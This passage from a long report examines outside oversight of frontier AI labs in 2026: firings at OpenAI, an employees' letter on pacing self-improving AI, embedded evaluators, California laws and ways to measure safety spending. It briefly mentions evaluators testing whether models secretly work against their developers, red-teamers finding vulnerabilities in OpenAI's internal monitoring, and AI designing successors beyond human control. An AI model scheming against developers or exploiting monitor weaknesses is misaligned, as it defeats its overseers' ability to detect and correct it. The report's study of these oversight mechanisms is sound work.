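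Other evidence fits the researchers' account. OpenAI removed three of its most prominent advocates of monitoring at once, just as its models were becoming harder to monitor. Korbak's contact with METR was part of his job, and OpenAI has not said publicly how he overstepped. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, says the company told him in 2024 exactly which action he was fired for.

Both accounts could also be partly true, since a manager who is tired of a critic may punish a breach he would overlook in someone else. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing what information the three shared or opened, who had approved it, and whether OpenAI had kept other employees who did the same, none of which is public.

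Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. Instead, OpenAI named METR in November as one of its first four embedded evaluators, though that is not evidence of why it fired the three.

The dismissals can frighten other employees, whatever the reason. Wang warned former colleagues that they "could be next, without being told why", and thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff weren't discussing the case. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. This matters most for staff who work with embedded evaluators, because their job includes sharing sensitive information. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rules the letter asked for.

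### The employees' letter on pacing

Wang and more than 1,300 others eventually signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The letter mainly concerned AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

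Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) after talking to signatories that many of them did not want a pause. They wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thought this distinction between preparing for a slowdown and demanding one was a main reason so many people could sign.

Wang gave a figure of 1,386 signatures and guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees. That implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, which is plausible. Some employees who didn't sign may not have seen the letter, and others may have agreed with it but preferred not to sign, so they can't all be counted as opponents.

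Amodei signed the letter, as did his co-founder Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. It was therefore not a revolt, and an employee took little risk by agreeing with them. The letter addressed the government, so the companies could endorse it without changing anything themselves.

Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work partly in response to the letter. OpenAI attributed its pause to the attack on Hugging Face, which is enough to explain it. The possibility that employees would leave may have had more influence than the letter. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its pause.

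The most effective protest by a frontier lab's staff was over Altman's removal from OpenAI, not over safety. He returned in November 2023 after about 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, and many threatened to leave. Kokotajlo, Leike and Aschenbrenner apparently did not sign. A company can keep running after losing a few worried researchers but not after losing nearly all its staff, so safety objectors would need far more support to have the same power.

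### Who writes when they leave

People who are content at work rarely publish essays about it, so resignation letters are a poor guide to what most employees think. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and 5% of them, or 250, are alarmed about safety. In a year, a fifth of the alarmed employees leave, and one in ten of those 50 writes an essay, producing five essays warning about safety. Of the 4,750 who aren't alarmed, a tenth leave, and one in 500 of those 475 writes about it, producing about one more essay. Five of the six essays would be warnings, although 95% of the staff weren't alarmed.

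If the alarmed share doubled to 10%, there would be ten warnings and still about one other essay. The proportion of warnings would barely change, from five in six to ten in eleven, but their number would double. A rise in public resignations can therefore mean that more employees are worried. It can also mean that worried employees have become more willing to write, which is quite likely after a post as famous as Coxon's. The numbers in this example are invented, and no lab publishes the real ones.

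The same thing happens in news coverage. Harsh Mehta, Behnam Neyshabur and Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic when Sharma did. They stayed in or around the AI industry, and none of them became known for issuing a warning.

Silence is weak evidence that staff are content. Hubinger and Marks share much of Coxon's fear and still work at Anthropic, which suggests that people who leave and people who stay may disagree less about the danger than about where they can do the most good. Others may keep quiet to protect their shares or careers. People who left OpenAI before May 2024 may have kept quiet because of its exit agreement. The people most opposed to building powerful AI probably never applied to a frontier lab.

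Hiring can also hide disagreement. Zarkesh writes that few people leave Anthropic, that it selects for altruistic employees, and that clever, well-meaning colleagues who share biases find them hard to see. If so, the company's low turnover partly reflects whom it hires and is weaker evidence that its policies are sound.

Former employees are most reliable about what they did and saw themselves. Robinson oversaw 12 safety reports, so he is a good witness to how hurried they were, but a weaker one on whether anyone elsewhere at OpenAI had a background in aviation or nuclear safety. Kokotajlo similarly couldn't speak to the reasons for all the resignations he had counted in 2024. Second-hand accounts are even less reliable. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every and doesn't work at a frontier lab, described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after the Hugging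 Face attack, in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

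## Outside checks on what labs spend on safety

None of the outside checks in place by late 2026 would reliably stop a frontier lab from quietly moving 50 safety researchers, or half of the chips they use, to other work. Employees would notice, but confidentiality keeps most of them from speaking, and few write about it when they leave. An outside check works only if someone can compare the lab's records with a rule or a promise, and the lab loses something if it falls short.

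### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators come closest to seeing those records. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic on 12 September to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their job is to verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and their training. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Anthropic chose and invited its evaluators, whereas bank supervisors have the backing of a regulator.

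In October, Anthropic announced that six employees of the nonprofit METR had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly if it thinks a redaction went too far.

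As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, the first evaluator Anthropic named, belongs to the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. These ties fit poorly with Anthropic's requirement, described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants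 s’installent chez Anthropic*, that evaluators hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to do without Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

METR is in a better position. It takes no payment from labs, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August.

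METR could probably report that a staff cut had weakened Anthropic's testing, because it is allowed to publish on the company's practices. It would be harder to show that the cut broke a promise, since Anthropic has not publicly promised any number of safety staff. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor figures such as the share of research compute that goes to safety. The evaluators could publish a finding that a figure was wrong, but they couldn't fine the company or make it return compute to safety research.

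### METR's review of Anthropic's progress

METR had already begun a separate investigation of Anthropic on 12 August. Its report, published on 5 November, estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

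The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive.

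METR's finding affects how to interpret a safety headcount, although METR wasn't measuring safety spending. Suppose each step in a model's abilities requires 100 person-months of safety work. Ten people can do that work in time if a step takes ten months, but if it takes five, the lab needs 20 people, and a team that stays at ten can finish only half the work. AI may also speed up the safety work, which would reduce the shortfall.

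Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, but a lab could also use it to hide how it divides its compute.

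The review also showed that an outsider's conclusion has little effect by itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't speaking for it, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If she is right, the policy calls for more caution, but Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. To its credit, Anthropic still gave METR deep access three months later.

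### OpenAI's more limited access

Sam Altman promised on the same day as Amodei that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November give them considerably less access than that. The terms below come mostly from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the first row repeats Anthropic's terms for comparison.

| Evaluator | People or time | What it examines | What it may publish |
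|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks, incidents and company practices | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with confidential details removed |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear |
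| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though most of the work is for OpenAI's researchers |

thezvi points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list and the one most likely to uncover a cut. Apollo's rules on interviews would also get in the way. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that her team has lost half its chips. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions.

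OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to freely. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Short assessments can still find problems. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But evaluators are short of time and staff too. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable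 than human researchers.

### California's laws and lawsuit

Embedded evaluation is voluntary, though OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits labs to independent assessment. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is binding. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the law requires certain developers of advanced AI to publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers who report serious risks.

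SB 53 covers documents, incidents and the treatment of employees, so it affects staffing and budgets only indirectly. If a lab's framework promised a minimum number of testers, the public could hold the lab to it. OpenAI's framework lets the company's leadership decide how to fund safeguards, so a cut would not necessarily contradict it. An employee who reported a cut would probably have a stronger claim to protection if she could connect it to a serious danger, for example because nobody now runs a test for biological weapons.

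California added two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state accredit independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from January 2029. Neither law requires labs to be audited, but an audit can help limit a company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors must not have a business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, which could be a problem for Accenture if it wanted to audit Anthropic. Days later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring forward some of the deadlines and raised the possibility of placing accredited verifiers inside frontier labs.

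California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, could bring a much heavier penalty. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the independent reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

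A court order could in principle affect staffing, since a judge who found the monitoring inadequate might require OpenAI to pay for more of it. But the state sued four months after the attack, and it would have much less to sue over if a lab cut its safety team and had no public incident.

### Shareholders and Amodei's proposed law

Anthropic took on new duties when its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that WPXI puts at $81 billion. A listed company in the United States must publish regular financial reports and may not mislead investors about anything material, roughly anything a reasonable investor would consider important. Regulators can penalise false statements, and shareholders can sue over them.

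These duties don't require companies to publish their safety budgets. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research, and Google's parent company and Meta have been listed for years without making it easy to count their safety staff. Moving 50 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees off safety work would affect less than 1% of the workforce and might not change total costs. The company would be in more trouble if it told investors that its safety effort was growing when it was shrinking. Even then, securities law protects shareholders, some of whom might welcome the cut.

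In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five principles. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to audits and to tests run by government agencies or organisations they license, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It would also slow frontier development by blocking the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

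None of the five principles sets a minimum for safety staff or spending. Mandatory evaluators could at least examine both, and a lab couldn't end their access when it became inconvenient. The limits on training could do more to raise safety budgets, because a lab that neglected safety would have to wait before building its next model. This would give the lab a commercial reason to pay for safety work, provided someone outside the lab judged whether the work was good enough.

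### A required share of research spending

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A share of the budget grows with the company, unlike a fixed sum. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $50 million a quarter each. If safety took 6% of research compute, and research took two-thirds of Anthropic's nearly $10 billion quarterly compute bill, the company was already spending about $400 million a quarter on compute for safety.

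A lab could meet the one-third target without changing its research. Suppose that of every 100 research chips, 6 do work that only improves safety, 30 do work that improves both safety and capability, and 64 do work that only improves capability. The 6 matches the share Anthropic reported for one week in July, and the other two numbers are invented. If the lab counted the 30 as safety work, its safety share would rise from 6% to 36%.

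| How the lab counts the shared work | Safety | Capability | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as capability | 6 | 94 | 6% |
| Half each | 21 | 79 | 21% |
| All as safety | 36 | 64 | 36% |

In the last row, the lab passes even though every chip is doing the same work as before. The lab could also classify capability experiments as product development, which would shrink the research total used to calculate the one-third share. Definitions can drift over time, as they did with OpenAI's 20% pledge.

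Even an honest lab might be tempted to relabel other work as safety. Going from 6% to 33% would mean using more than five times as much compute for safety, and its researchers might not have enough good experiments ready to run. The target would still put pressure on executives who now give safety very little compute, so it could do some good even if labs met part of it by relabelling.

A better measure would separate work that serves only safety from shared work and keep the same definitions from year to year. It would count full-time equivalent staff in alignment, misuse, security and testing separately, so that hiring 100 security engineers couldn't hide the loss of 20 alignment researchers. The lab would also publish how much compute safety teams requested and received, how many days each planned test had between the finished model and the launch, and which tests it shortened or dropped.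 Embedded evaluators could compare these figures with the lab's staff lists, chip logs and release records.

### Independent safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, publishes a regular scorecard. The institute's own position on AI is well known, but it leaves the grading to seven outside reviewers, who assess companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave these grades in July, with scores on a scale where an A is 4.0:

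| Company | Overall grade | Score | Previous grade | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
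| Mistral | F | 0.33 | None | F | F |

Existential safety was the industry's weakest category, with no company scoring above a D+. The index appeared before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and before the summer's changes to its safety teams, so OpenAI's C doesn't reflect either.

The reviewers relied mostly on published policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, and on a survey by the institute. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so their low grades may partly reflect how little they disclose. A bad grade can embarrass a company, but it carries no penalty. A lab could halve its alignment team without changing any document the reviewers read, and its grade would probably stay the same until a journalist or former employee revealed the cut.
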